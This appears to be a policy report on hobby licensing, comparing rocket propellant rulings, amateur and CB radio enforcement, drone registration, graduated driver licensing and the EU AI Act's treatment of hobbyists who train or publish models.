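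The appeals court was less deferential. The deciding fact in its opinion, published in FindLaw's *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms, and Explosives*, was that ATF had never said how fast a material must burn to deflagrate. The agency had written only that deflagration was "much faster" than ordinary burning, such as a candle's. A text that ATF cited gave speeds in metres per second for deflagration and millimetres per second for ordinary burning. Another source in the case gave speeds of 3.81 to 101.6 millimetres per second for compounds containing APCP, so even the fastest burned at only about a tenth of a metre per second.

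ATF argued that propellants deflagrate and that APCP is a propellant. The judges replied that no evidence showed that all propellants burn at similar speeds. In February 2006 they sent the case back for a better explanation but left the classification in place. They stressed that they were not ruling that APCP was harmless, or even that ATF had reached the wrong answer.

A week later, ATF's *Hobby Rocket Motors Questions and Answers Update* (2006) promised that the agency would test APCP and build a fuller case. That October, ATF reaffirmed that APCP was an explosive, this time with a threshold for burning speed. The clubs submitted evidence that APCP could burn more slowly than the threshold. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Tripoli Rocketry Association, Inc. v. Bureau of Alcohol Tobacco & Firearms* (2009) that ATF had given no reason for rejecting that evidence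 and seemed to have dismissed it merely because it contradicted the agency's conclusion.

Walton, who had sided with ATF five years earlier, vacated the classification on 16 March 2009. He chose this over sending it back to ATF again and leaving it in force meanwhile, because the clubs had waited nine years, ATF had already had a second chance, and he saw no serious threat to public safety in ending the controls. ATF remained free to write a better rule or ask Congress to name APCP in the law.

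The court never decided whether 62.5 grams was a reasonable limit, because the question no longer mattered once APCP was not classed as an explosive. ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) confirmed that nobody needed a federal explosives permit for motors containing only APCP, whatever their size. The agency continued to regulate igniters and some black-powder motors.

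ATF could probably have avoided much of this by publishing a burning speed at the start, testing hobby propellant against it and answering the clubs' evidence. The FAA's limits were little more scientific, but the FAA published them in draft, replied to objections and changed several of the limits.

### Bought and home-made motors

Most high-power fliers buy motors and never mix propellant, much as most hobbyist AI developers start with someone else's base model. Some motors are single-use. Others are kits of ready-made propellant pieces that the flier loads into a reusable case. The clubs' testing committees certify both kinds against NFPA 1125, the fire code for motor manufacturing, and can withdraw a motor's certification if it turns out to be unsafe.

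This leaves the flier with less to get wrong. A Level 1 candidate has to build a sound rocket and choose a suitable motor, but can rely on the manufacturer and the testers for the motor's thrust and the strength of its case. Both clubs require certified motors for certification flights, so neither tests whether a candidate can make a motor.

NAR bans home-made motors from its launches. The Tripoli Rocketry Association allows them, as "research motors", but only for members who hold Level 2 or higher and stay within the total impulse that their level permits. Until January 2023 Tripoli held separate launches for research and commercial motors, but it now allows both at the same event.

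Tripoli's rules for research motors deal with dangers that the certification levels don't cover. Members may use only certain propellants, including APCP, mixtures of potassium nitrate and particular sugars, and hybrids that combine nitrous oxide with a solid fuel. They can't make motor cases from PVC pipe, which can burst into sharp pieces, or use a motor that someone has sold for profit. A certified motor also becomes a research motor if a member deliberately modifies it, because the original tests no longer show how it will behave.

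Making motors is a small part of the hobby, which the FAA attributed in 2007 to most hobbyists' lack of expertise and manufacturing ability. The 2009 ruling removed one legal obstacle, since people no longer needed a federal explosives licence to make APCP. Tripoli's restrictions bind its members and anyone at its launches. Someone who makes motors alone and flies them on private land must still follow FAA rules and any state or local law, but no club will check the motor first.

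## Do radio amateurs and rocket fliers obey the rules, and who enforces them?

A range safety officer can stop a rocket before launch, but nobody checks a radio amateur's signal before it goes out, so the FCC usually learns about a violation only after someone complains. Few radio amateurs face penalties, and by 2008 the rocket clubs had reported no serious accidents to the FAA, but these records are weak evidence that graded permission makes people safer. Studies of teenage drivers provide better evidence, and their results are mixed.

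### How often the FCC acts against amateurs

ARRL's *FCC License Counts* (2026) lists 735,304 people with an active American amateur licence on 10 April 2026. About 49 percent were Technicians, 25 percent Generals and 21 percent Extras, and the rest held the two classes that the FCC no longer issues. ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019) put the total at 755,430 at the end of 2018. By April 2026 it had fallen by almost 3 percent, although the General and Extra classes had both grown. A licence lasts ten years, so these figures include people who haven't used a transmitter for a long time.

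The FCC takes formal action against very few radio amateurs. In the first quarter of 2013 it issued 23 enforcement actions, according to ARRL's *FCC Announces Enforcement Actions for January-March 2013* (2013), and separately fined one person $10,000 and another $25,000. ARRL's *FCC Enforcement Actions for October-December 2012* (2013) reports only ten cases in the previous quarter. Even 23 actions a quarter would be about one a year for every 8,000 of today's licensees, and some of the people the FCC acted against had no licence.

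Recent figures are less complete. Witte's *FCC Enforcement Actions*, a personal selection by an amateur who teaches licence classes, lists seven actions from June 2022 to May 2024. Only three involved licensed amateurs, and two of those were against the same man, first for a stuck transmitter and later for a cloned radio that transmitted on the State of Colorado's network. The other four concerned different radio services or, in one case, a skydiving company that used an amateur frequency without a licence. Because the list is selective, the true number may be higher. For comparison, the FCC issued six fines and proposed ten more against pirate broadcasters in the 2025 fiscal year.

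Such low numbers could mean that nearly everyone obeys the rules or that the FCC seldom checks. Witte leans towards the second explanation. He writes that the FCC usually acts only after a problem has become a big nuisance, and that someone who makes a simple mistake once or twice is highly unlikely to hear from the agency.

### The Idaho firefighting case

ARRL's *FCC Upholds Record $34,000 Forfeiture Against Amateur Licensee* concerns Jason Frawley, who interrupted firefighters during a wildfire. He held an Extra licence, the highest class, and owned a company that held several radio licences.

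In July 2021, crews near Elk River, Idaho, were directing aircraft over a 1,000-acre fire on 151.145 megahertz, a frequency that amateurs may not use. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025), Frawley transmitted on the frequency on two consecutive days to warn the crews of hazards at a radio relay site. He called himself "comm tech" and said he was at the Elk River airstrip. The operations section chief left the fire, drove to the airstrip and told him to stop.

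The Forest Service complained to the FCC, and a Forest Service agent interviewed Frawley on 22 July. Frawley admitted that he had transmitted without a licence for the frequency. In June 2022 the FCC proposed a fine of $34,000, made up of $10,000 for each of the two days of unlicensed operation and $7,000 for each day of interference.

Frawley replied that he had transmitted six times, not eight, for less than a minute in total, and that he had only wanted to help. He also argued that the FCC should have warned him first. The FCC answered that the number of transmissions didn't matter because it set the fine by the day, and that the law didn't require an earlier warning. It also said that interference is "willful" if someone means to transmit, whatever the motive. It accepted that Frawley's finances, taken alone, could justify a smaller fine, but gave more weight to the danger to firefighters.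 One commissioner dissented. The FCC released its final order in January 2025, almost three and a half years after the fire.

A harder exam would probably not have prevented this, because someone with the top licence and a radio business almost certainly knew which frequencies amateurs may use. The threat of losing the right to transmit might deter such a person.

A case in Pittsburgh looks more like an accident that training could prevent. ARRL's *FCC Warns Licensee on Out-of-Band Transmissions* (2026) describes a fairly new Technician who had programmed a handheld radio to listen to the county's emergency channel. Its "Audio Relay" feature was on, so the radio retransmitted what it received and interfered with the emergency services. FCC agents traced the signal to his home, he gave them the radio, and the interference stopped. The FCC sent him a warning letter. He had passed the entry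 exam, but an exam can't cover every feature of every radio.

### Why agents can find a transmitter from outside

Frawley announced where he was, but agents can usually find a transmitter without such help. Anyone who receives a radio signal can measure the direction it comes from. An agent turns a directional antenna until the signal is strongest, then draws a line on a map in that direction. A second measurement from another place gives a second line, and the transmitter should be near where the two lines cross. A three-degree error moves a line by about 500 metres at a distance of ten kilometres, so agents drive closer and measure again until they reach a single building.

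In March 2026, after several complaints from licensed amateurs, FCC agents in Los Angeles used direction finding to trace a station on 146.415 megahertz to a house in Bell, California. The FCC's *Notice of Unlicensed Operation* (2026) reports that the agents heard the operator transmitting. He had no amateur licence, and the FCC ordered him to stop at once.

The FCC can sometimes locate an offending station from far away. In a comment on Witte's article, another amateur recalls phoning the FCC about someone who kept transmitting fan noise over a group's shortwave conversations. An official located the station within a couple of minutes, and the noise stopped when the amateur mentioned the call on the air. This is one man's recollection, but it illustrates why radio rules are fairly easy to enforce. Anyone who jams a distant station has to transmit a signal, which can be traced to the antenna.

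Agents can therefore establish where a transmission came from without entering a home. They may still want to inspect the equipment, and a licensee who refuses commits a further violation. ARRL's *FCC Issues Notice of Violation for Unauthorized One-Way Transmissions* (2025) reports that agents traced transmissions on 7.200 megahertz to an amateur, who then refused an inspection.

Excess power is much harder to detect from a distance. A listener can measure a signal's frequency and width precisely, but its strength depends on the antenna, the distance and the atmosphere as well as the transmitter. An amateur who uses 2,000 watts instead of the permitted 1,500 produces a signal only about 1.2 decibels stronger, a smaller change than ordinary fading often causes. Some of the people who told Ofcom that amateurs regularly broke the British power limits may well have been right, but a regulator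 would struggle to prove it without inspecting the equipment.

### Volunteers who monitor the bands

After closing several regional offices and reducing its field staff, the FCC proposed a partnership with the ARRL, the national association for amateur radio. Under the partnership, described in the ARRL's *Volunteer Monitor Program*, the association trains volunteers to listen to the amateur bands and collect evidence. It refers flagrant cases to the FCC, which gives them priority over ordinary complaints. A retired lawyer from the FCC's enforcement bureau runs the programme.

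The volunteers can't fine anyone. Their coordinator sends operators advisory notices explaining what went wrong, to try to settle the matter before the FCC gets involved. ARRL's *January 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists 11 notices in a month when volunteers listened for 4,439 hours, or about one for every 400 hours. Five of the 11 went to people operating outside their licence class.

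Volunteers listened for a record 6,221 hours in October 2021. ARRL's *November 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report* (2021) lists, by location, another 11 operators who received notices, three of them for operating outside their licence class. Two of those three held General licences and were transmitting in a part of the 40-metre band reserved for Extra licensees. Most of the others had signals that were too wide, or had kept using a relay station after the person responsible for it told them to stop. The coordinator referred only one case to the FCC for enforcement.

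So 8 of these 22 notices concerned the tiers themselves. That may partly be because such violations are easy to prove. Amateurs have to give their call signs on the air, and anyone can look up a call sign's licence class in the FCC's public records. The problem also seems to persist. After the July 2025 monitoring report again mentioned Technicians on frequencies closed to them, AK9R (2025), an amateur who signs with his call sign, called it "a recurring issue" on a mailing list for radio owners. He suggested that teachers and examiners remind new licensees how limited their shortwave permissions are.

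Many people cross these boundaries by accident. ARRL's *April 2021 Volunteer Monitor Program Report Released* (2021) says that 21 operators in 14 states received notices after a single international contest. On the band they were using, American amateurs may transmit voice only above 7.125 megahertz. In the usual voice mode, a signal extends about three kilohertz below the frequency on the radio's display, so someone who tunes to 7.127 transmits partly outside the limit. The operators had been answering two Canadian stations, and in the rush of a contest it is easy to forget to allow for the signal's width.

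This evidence doesn't establish a violation rate, because the volunteers don't listen to a random sample of conversations and may spend more time where they expect trouble. Still, thousands of hours of monitoring led to only about a dozen notices a month, mostly for technical faults, which is consistent with serious misconduct being uncommon.

The licence also gives the authorities some leverage. In 2021 the coordinator told an operator in Los Angeles that the FCC had been asked to refuse his next renewal unless he resolved a dispute over interference. Operators who value the hobby have a good reason to cooperate, since without a licence they lose all legal access to the amateur bands. The threat matters much less to people like the operator in Bell, who never had a licence.

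### Rocketry's safety record

When the FAA wrote its current rocket rules in 2008, it had long relied on state and local law, its own analysis and the hobby's voluntary self-regulation, and it concluded that these had adequately protected the public. The National Association of Rocketry and Tripoli had reported no serious accidents, and the FAA knew of no harm to outsiders from current amateur launches, especially those the associations oversaw. It also credited the associations with protecting spectators well.

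The FAA still decided to regulate more closely because more people were taking part and their rockets performed better. It had no reports of accidents from launches of larger rockets, but warned that these launches could be considerably riskier.

The FAA's account of past accidents deserves some caution. The evidence on serious accidents came from two associations that promote the hobby, one of which was arguing for simpler rules in the same proceeding. The FAA didn't say what counted as serious. People might never report a burn in a garage or a near miss on a private field to either association. The statement is 18 years old, so it can't show how safe the larger and more numerous flights since then have been.

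The FAA's statement also doesn't include the number of flights, which is needed to estimate the risk per flight. If each flight carries the same small risk, *p*, of a serious accident, the chance of no such accident in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 10,000 flights without a serious accident, the risk could still plausibly be as high as one in 3,300. After a million, it would probably be below one in 330,000.

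A total for the whole hobby wouldn't be enough either, because most amateur rockets, as the FAA noted, are small and pose little danger. Millions of safe flights with cardboard models are almost no evidence about the risk from a class N motor. A useful accident rate would separate flights by motor class and include flights outside club launches, which are likely to be the worst reported.

### How the rocket clubs enforce their rules

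The clubs cannot fine anyone, but they control several things that fliers need, including permission to launch. The range safety officer can refuse a flight before the rocket can hurt anyone, which is quicker than anything the FCC can do.

Insurance gives the clubs a further reason to be strict. Members have liability cover for flights that follow the safety code, and landowners often ask for proof of insurance before they allow launches from their fields. A club that ignores violations may lose its cover, and then its launch site. Members also have reason to watch each other, because everyone at the launch would suffer if one flier caused an accident.

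Dealers also check certificates before selling high-power motors, which NFPA 1127 restricts to certified users. Certification lapses when membership does, so expulsion from a club is a fairly severe punishment. An expelled member loses the insurance, the certificate and the usual way to buy large motors.

This works because most people who want to fly large rockets have to go through the clubs and sellers. It does little about people who make their own motors and fly alone.

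### Did the tiers make people safer?

People choose whether to take the tests, so the good records in both hobbies don't show that tiers work. Someone who spends months preparing for a Level 3 rocket flight or studies for the amateur Extra exam was probably patient and careful to begin with. If such people cause little trouble, their character may explain it better than anything they learned. The same problem affects comparisons between licensed amateurs and Citizens Band users, who took no exam.

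Under-reporting could make both hobbies look better than they are. The FCC hears about interference that annoys someone, and the rocket clubs hear mainly about accidents at their own launches. Serious accidents are also so rare that a few good or bad years may reflect luck.

The effect of the tiers is also hard to separate from that of the other precautions. At most events, Level 1 and Level 3 fliers both submit to inspection, launch from a safe distance and use tested motors. If nobody gets hurt, the distance alone may be the reason, because people standing 500 feet away are fairly safe from a motor that bursts on the pad, whether or not the flier passed a written test.

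Changes in the rules could be a better test than comparing volunteers. In 2007 the FCC gave every Technician some shortwave permissions without a further exam. The people were the same before and after, so a jump in complaints about Technicians on those frequencies would have suggested that the missing exam mattered. Researchers have used similar rule changes to study teenage drivers, who crash often enough for such comparisons.

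### What happened when teenagers got driving licences in steps

Graduated driver licensing lets new drivers onto the road in three stages. Learners may drive only with a supervising adult. An intermediate licence allows solo driving but usually bans it late at night and limits the number of young passengers, because teenagers crash more in both situations. A full licence removes these limits. American states introduced these programmes at different times from the mid-1990s, so researchers could compare states with and without them while accounting for national trends.

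The Cochrane review *Graduated Driver Licensing for Reducing Motor Vehicle Crashes Among Young Drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) covers 34 studies. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population typically fell by 15.5 percent in the first year, and crashes that injured someone typically fell by 21 percent. The estimates varied a lot, partly because the programmes did, but they consistently showed a fall.

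The effect on older teenagers is less clear. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) analysed fatal crashes across the United States from 1986 to 2007. It compared strong programmes, which restricted both night driving and passengers, with licensing that had none of the main graduated elements.

| Age of driver | Fatal crashes per head under a strong programme | 95 percent confidence interval |
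|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26 percent lower | 35 to 16 percent lower |
| 17 | 9 percent lower | 17 percent lower to 1 percent higher |
| 18 | 12 percent higher | 1 to 23 percent higher |
| 19 | 5 percent higher | 2 percent lower to 13 percent higher |
| 16 to 19 together | 3 percent lower | 8 percent lower to 3 percent higher |

The large benefit at 16 comes with an apparent harm at 18, and the results for all four ages combined are consistent with no effect. One possible reason for the harm at 18 is that teenagers who drive less at 16 have less experience two years later. Another is that most states applied the programme only to people under 18, so some teenagers may have waited until their eighteenth birthday and gone straight to a full licence, without the supervised practice or the early restrictions.

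Other researchers doubt that the increase at 18 is real. The lower end of its confidence interval is only just above zero, and states with strong programmes may have differed from others in ways the analysis missed. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2013) pooled earlier studies in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Teenage Drivers* and found about 22 percent fewer crashes at 16, 6 percent fewer at 17 and essentially no change at 18, which would leave a clear overall benefit.

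New Jersey applies its programme to new drivers under 21, so nobody can avoid it by waiting until 18. *Evaluation of New Jersey's Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (Williams, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2010) found that crash rates fell among both 17- and 18-year-olds. One state's result can't settle the dispute, but it suggests that the harm seen elsewhere, if real, comes partly from letting people skip the lower tiers.

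Even where crashes fell, teenagers may not have become better drivers. In *Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure*, Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010) estimated separately how much teenagers drove and how risky their driving was. They concluded that the programmes reduced crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds by keeping them off the road, especially at night, and found no improvement in how well teenagers drove afterwards.

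The restrictions on beginners therefore seem to matter more than the tests for moving up. By that standard, the rocket clubs' limits on motor size and Britain's limits on transmitting power are more promising than the American radio classes, which barely limit a beginner's power. But people can lose the benefit of a lower tier's restrictions by getting around them, and a graded scheme may do little for safety once its restrictions end.

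## What happens to a licence when the equipment becomes cheap and common?

A licence is easier to enforce in a small hobby whose members expect someone to check on them. Two American hobbies grew too large for this once anyone could buy the equipment. Citizens Band (CB) radio, a short-range voice service, grew so fast in the 1970s that the FCC eventually stopped licensing its users. Drones brought millions of people into a hobby that model aircraft clubs had largely run themselves, and the FAA responded by requiring registration and, later, a free test.

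### A radio licence with no exam

The FCC created a radio service for ordinary citizens in 1945, but few people could afford equipment for its frequencies. By 1958 the agency had issued only 40,000 licences. That year it opened a new class of service, soon known as CB, on frequencies that allowed cheaper sets. According to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), an audit for Congress, the FCC meant the new class for business messages, necessary personal calls and emergencies.

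Applicants took no exam and didn't have to show that they needed a radio. They paid $20 for five years' permission to transmit. This was a licence, because transmitting without it was illegal, but in practice it worked much like registration.

The rules also didn't fit what many buyers wanted. Many had bought CB sets to chat, but from 1965 the FCC banned hobby conversation and required users to stay silent for five minutes after talking for five. Users also had to give their call signs, but many preferred names such as Silver Fox or Bootlegger. Failure to identify a station made up a quarter of the 9,600 violations the FCC cited in fiscal year 1974. In 1975 the agency removed chat from its list of banned uses.

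### The surge of the 1970s

CB radio sales first passed a million sets a year in 1973 and roughly doubled in each of the next three years, according to AP's *CB Radio Guide* (1977). By 1977 Americans had about 20 million sets, from more than 70 makers and importers. Truckers used them to warn each other about speed checks, and 42 of the 45 states that answered the auditors reported that people used CB to break the law or avoid the police.

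The FCC couldn't keep up with applications for CB licences. In *C B Radio*, FCC commissioner Quello (1976) put the number at about 600,000 a month and admitted that long delays had often led people to transmit illegally while they waited. An official had told the auditors that an examiner could spend only about two minutes on each application. Even at that speed, 600,000 applications would take 20,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 125 people. In 1976 the FCC introduced a temporary permit that let buyers start transmitting as soon as they had posted their applications.

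The FCC had already cut the fee from $20 to $4 in early 1975, and GAO expected this to bring some unlicensed users into the system. The number of licences rose from 1.5 million in June 1975 to more than five million by October 1976, but sales were growing so fast that this doesn't show whether the lower fee improved compliance. In January 1977, after losing in court over its fee schedule, the FCC stopped charging.

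Nobody knew how many people used CB radio without a licence. The FCC estimated that about a third of serious violators had no licence, while other estimates ran from 50 to 80 percent of all violators. These figures leave out anyone who transmitted politely and never attracted attention. Inspections of trucks with CB radios gave a fairer sample and found that nearly 57 percent of the operators had no licence. But truckers who used CB to avoid the police had a particular reason to stay anonymous, so the rate among other users may have been lower.

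### Why the FCC could not enforce it

FCC engineers could trace a CB set by direction finding, as they do with amateur stations, but finding one violator took up to an hour. The agency wanted 13 travelling teams and had money for four. If those four teams had each found one violator an hour, four hours a night, 250 nights a year, they would have found 4,000 people a year, with 1.5 million CB licences in force.

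The teams' visits had no lasting effect, and the FCC measured even the short-term effect badly. It compared violations before and after each visit, but often did the second count on a Sunday evening, when people probably used their radios differently.

Fines made a CB licence less attractive, because the FCC could fine licensed users but not unlicensed ones, who usually got a warning letter for the same offence. Congress did not correct this until 1978. The fines were small, though, because the FCC routinely cut them from $100 to $25. From 1972 to 1974 it assessed $488,000 in fines and collected $105,902.

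The Justice Department had seen the problem before the biggest years of growth. *FCC enforcement relating to citizen band radios* (1974), from its Office of Legal Counsel, called the rules "virtually unenforceable". Radios were easy to get, and violations were common and hard to detect. Prosecutors and courts also considered the violations harmless, so they were reluctant to pursue them. The government could still win individual cases. All 29 truckers it prosecuted after two enforcement drives in 1974 pleaded guilty or lost at trial.

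In 1975 the FCC proposed that every new CB set automatically transmit a code identifying itself. The agency expected it to take six to eight years for most sets in use to have the feature, and knew that some owners would disable it. The FCC would also have needed a record of who owned each set, including those sold second-hand. It never introduced the system for CB.

### The end of individual licences

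The Ford administration considered dropping the citizen's band radio licence in 1976 and invited manufacturers and user groups to the White House to discuss it. To the staff's surprise, the guests wanted to keep it. A memo in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Citizen's Band Radio* (1976) records their view that a licence reminded users that they were responsible for their sets. Some thought issuing a permanent licence at the shop counter might work better than requiring an application by post. The Council of Economic Advisers believed that the licence did nothing for law enforcement, but the staff saw no point in pushing to abolish it against the wishes of manufacturers and users.

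A reminder of responsibility may have some value, but people who never apply for a licence won't receive it. The guests were company executives and leaders of volunteer groups, who were probably more conscientious than the average buyer.

The *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* allowed the FCC to let people use CB without individual licences if it found this was in the public interest. The FCC did so in 1983. Anyone could then buy a set and talk, but they still had to obey the rules on channels, power and equipment. Congress also changed the law on fines that year to cover people who transmitted under this general permission.

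The same 1982 Act that allowed the CB licence to be dropped also let licensed amateurs prepare and run the exams for amateur radio, which was a cheap way to keep that licence. Amateur radio had an exam that volunteers could take over, and enough people willing to do the work. CB licensing involved only a form, so handing the paperwork to someone else would have saved little.

Controls on CB equipment outlasted the CB licence. In January 1975 the FCC banned the sale and import of amplifiers for CB frequencies, some of which cost less than $85 and raised a set's power to about ten times the legal limit. *Public Law 106-521* (2000) let states and local governments help enforce the federal rules on CB equipment. A ban on sales needs far fewer inspections than a licence for every user, but it does nothing about amplifiers people already own.

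The FCC could justify giving up on licensing CB radio users because most of the harm they caused was a nuisance, such as a crowded channel or interference on a neighbour's television. That would have been much harder if a single careless user could have killed someone.

### How a task force arrived at 250 grams

A falling drone can kill someone. In October 2015 the FAA asked the UAS Registration Task Force which drones were too small to need registration. Its 25 members, including drone makers, airline pilots, police chiefs, the model aircraft association, Amazon and Walmart, met for three days. The resulting *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015) sets out a calculation for the threshold that anyone can check, which is rare for a hobby.

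The task force started from a British defence study in which an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy had a 30 percent chance of killing a person it hit on the head. It found the study through a later American report.

It then worked out how heavy a drone would have to be to reach 80 joules in a fall. A falling object stops accelerating when air resistance equals its weight:

*mg* = ½*ρSCv*²

Here *m* is the drone's mass, *g* is gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), *ρ* is the density of air (1.225 kilograms per cubic metre) and *v* is the final speed. The task force assumed an area *S* of 0.02 square metres, about the size of a paperback, and a drag coefficient *C* of 0.3. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so at the final speed it equals *m*²*g*/(*ρSC*). If this is 80 joules, the mass is about 245 grams and the speed is about 25.6 metres per second. The task force rounded these to 250 grams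 and 25 metres per second, or 57 miles per hour.

Finally, it estimated how often such a drone would kill someone on the ground. It multiplied the drone's area by the number of people per square metre, the share of them outdoors and exposed, and the chance that a hit is fatal, then divided by the hours between failures:

0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 100 = 4.7 × 10⁻⁸

The risk from a 250-gram drone is less than one death in 20 million flight hours. The task force compared this with an acceptable risk of about one in a billion for commercial air transport and an actual risk of about one in 20,000 for general aviation, which includes private flying. The drone's risk was between the two, and most members found it acceptable.

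| Assumption | Value | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 100 hours | A round number; at 10 hours the risk is ten times higher |
| People on the ground | 10,000 per square mile, or 0.0039 per square metre | Typical of a dense city, where the rules already barred flights over unprotected people |
| Share of people exposed | 20 percent | Much too low for a crowded park or beach |
| Chance that a hit kills | 30 percent | Applies to a blow to the head, not the shoulder or leg |
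| Drag coefficient | 0.3 | Low for a tumbling drone with four arms; a value of 1 would raise the threshold to about 450 grams |

The formula also treats a person as a single point, so it counts a hit only when that point is under the drone's 0.02 square metres. If a head measures 15 by 20 centimetres from above, the drone can touch it from anywhere within about 0.1 square metres, which makes a hit five times as likely. The assumption about city crowds makes the estimate too high, so the errors partly cancel out, though by an unknown amount.

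A bigger problem is that the estimate of deaths barely depends on weight. If a heavier drone of the same size killed everyone it hit, the chance of death would rise from 30 to 100 percent, but the total risk would still be only about one death in 6.4 million hours, some 300 times below the figure for general aviation. Lawfare pointed out that the task force gave no risk figures for drones of other weights. Without them, its calculation shows that 250 grams is fairly safe but not that 500 grams is too dangerous. The task force effectively set the weight limit at the start, when it chose 80 joules.

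The task force also left collisions with aircraft out of the calculation because it had no data on them, even though protecting aircraft was one of the FAA's main reasons for regulating drones. Some members wanted the FAA to consider its 25 years of records on birds. Birds averaging four pounds had very rarely caused fatal crashes, even though billions of them share the low altitudes where drones fly. Members from crewed aviation replied, in effect, that a drone might damage an engine differently and that nobody had tested this.

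Other members thought the 250-gram limit would make the scheme look silly by covering toys, and noted that other countries were using or considering 1 or 2 kilograms. A few wanted no exemption. The members agreed on 250 grams for registration only, and asked the FAA not to reuse the limit for flying restrictions unless safety required it. Manufacturers soon designed drones to weigh less than the limit. DJI, the largest drone maker, released a 249-gram model in 2019.

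### Struck down and restored

The FAA's registration rule for model aircraft took effect on 21 December 2015. The task force had wanted registration to be free, or to cost a tenth of a cent if the law required a fee, but the FAA charged $5. *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, reports that people who failed to register risked up to three years in prison.

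John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in Washington, sued the FAA. In 2012 Congress had barred the agency from making any new rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions. The owner had to fly it only for recreation, follow the safety guidelines of a national hobby organisation, keep it to 55 pounds or less, give way to crewed aircraft and notify any airport within five miles. Congress had in effect left oversight of these fliers to their clubs, much as the FAA leaves rocket clubs to test their own members.

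The FAA argued that federal law had always required owners to register aircraft, and that it had chosen not to enforce this against hobbyists. On 19 May 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta*, a federal appeals court rejected this argument because the registration rule created new duties, fees and penalties. The FAA also argued that registration would improve safety. Judge Brett Kavanaugh replied that Congress could change its 2012 law, but until then the court had to follow it as written. Lawfare noticed that the FAA was still telling owners on its website to register after the ruling.

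The court struck down the rule only for model aircraft, and it did not consider whether 250 grams was a sensible limit. Congress restored registration that December in an annual defence act. Taylor had also challenged a separate FAA rule on small drones in August 2016, but he lost that case in July 2018, when Garland (2018) held in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* that the FAA could regulate recreational aircraft that didn't meet all five conditions. Taylor's earlier victory had depended on one sentence in a statute, and Congress repealed that exemption later in 2018, within 18 months of the ruling.

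### A test that nobody fails

The 2018 law that repealed the exemption also required recreational fliers to pass a safety test. The FAA launched the free online test in June 2021. It applies to drones of any weight, including those too light to need registration. Someone who chooses a wrong answer sees an explanation and tries again, so everyone who finishes passes. The test therefore works as a short lesson and can't keep an incompetent person from flying.

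Neither the FAA nor the organisations that run the test keep a record of who has passed. A flier who loses the certificate has to take the test again. This protects privacy and keeps the scheme cheap, but the FAA can't compare a list of certificates with its register of owners.

In March 2024 the FAA began to enforce remote identification, a modern version of the system the FCC had proposed for CB. Most drones that need registration must broadcast a number, their position and the location of the controller or take-off point. People nearby can receive the signal on a phone, but only the FAA can connect the number to a name. Owners of older drones can add a broadcast module or fly without one at approved sites, many of which belong to model aircraft clubs.

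It is hard to tell how many people comply. A recreational owner gets one registration number for any number of drones, and there is no complete list of buyers to compare with the register. A rise in registrations could mean better compliance or simply more drones. Surveys may miss people who ignore the rules, because they may ignore the survey too. Remote identification allows a better check, because a researcher with radar or cameras could count the drones in an area and see how many broadcast nothing. That would give a rate for one kind of violation in one place, but it wouldn't show how many fliers had taken the test.

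### What the rocket clubs had

High-power rocket fliers use up a motor or a load of propellant on every flight, so they keep going back to dealers who check their certificates. People buy a CB set or a drone once, as they do a home computer, and may never deal with the seller again, so the first sale is the only convenient time to check them. Some of the task force's members therefore wanted drone buyers to register in the shop, but most believed that the FAA had no power to require it, since the law let the agency regulate flying but not selling. Without that legal obstacle, a rule for a few large retailers would have covered a good share of buyers, and Best Buy, Walmart and Amazon all had seats on the task force.

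Having only a few major drone makers helped with remote identification, because they could build it into new models. It helps less with home-made drones or with owners who know how to switch the signal off.

A large rocket also needs an open field and FAA clearance, so fliers use the same few sites, where a safety officer can refuse a launch. A drone can take off from a back garden, and truckers used CB on the road, so clubs couldn't supervise people they never met. CB clubs did exist, and GAO thought that pressure from other members might improve behaviour. But an expelled rocket flier loses insurance and the ability to buy motors, and a CB user who annoyed other members lost nothing as valuable.

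Violations were easy enough to notice in both mass-market hobbies. Anyone with a CB set could hear people breaking the rules, and anyone can see a drone over a stadium. Identifying the person responsible is much harder than at a rocket launch, where the flier is standing by the pad. A CB user could give a false name and drive away. A drone's operator may be several streets away, and the registration number is in small print on the drone, so a bystander can usually read it only after the drone has landed or crashed.

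## What do AI rules already ask of a person who trains or modifies a model?

As of December 2026, nobody in the European Union or the United States needs a licence to train or modify an AI model at home. Most existing rules apply to companies that release very large models, but some can also apply to a hobbyist who publishes a model in Europe. A new EU ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes has no compute threshold.

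### Private training and publication in Europe

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, mainly regulates what people release. Its article on scope, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act*, exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and models made only for scientific research. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a gaming card and keeps it for private use therefore has no duties as its "provider", the Act's term for whoever releases a model under their own name.

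A private person who releases a model for free can still be its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), uploading a model to a public repository for the first time can place it on the market, and the provider is the uploader, not the site. If a volunteer group has a model built, the group's coordinator is usually the provider, so one member of a loose online group could be responsible for all of its paperwork.

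However, the duties apply only if the person supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, quotes the EU's general handbook on product law, which in principle excludes "occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists". Whether a supply counts as commercial depends on how regularly the person supplies the product, what it is and what they intend. The guide also mentions the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which does not treat free software as commercial if its maker earns nothing from it, but that law probably doesn't bind anyone interpreting the AI Act.

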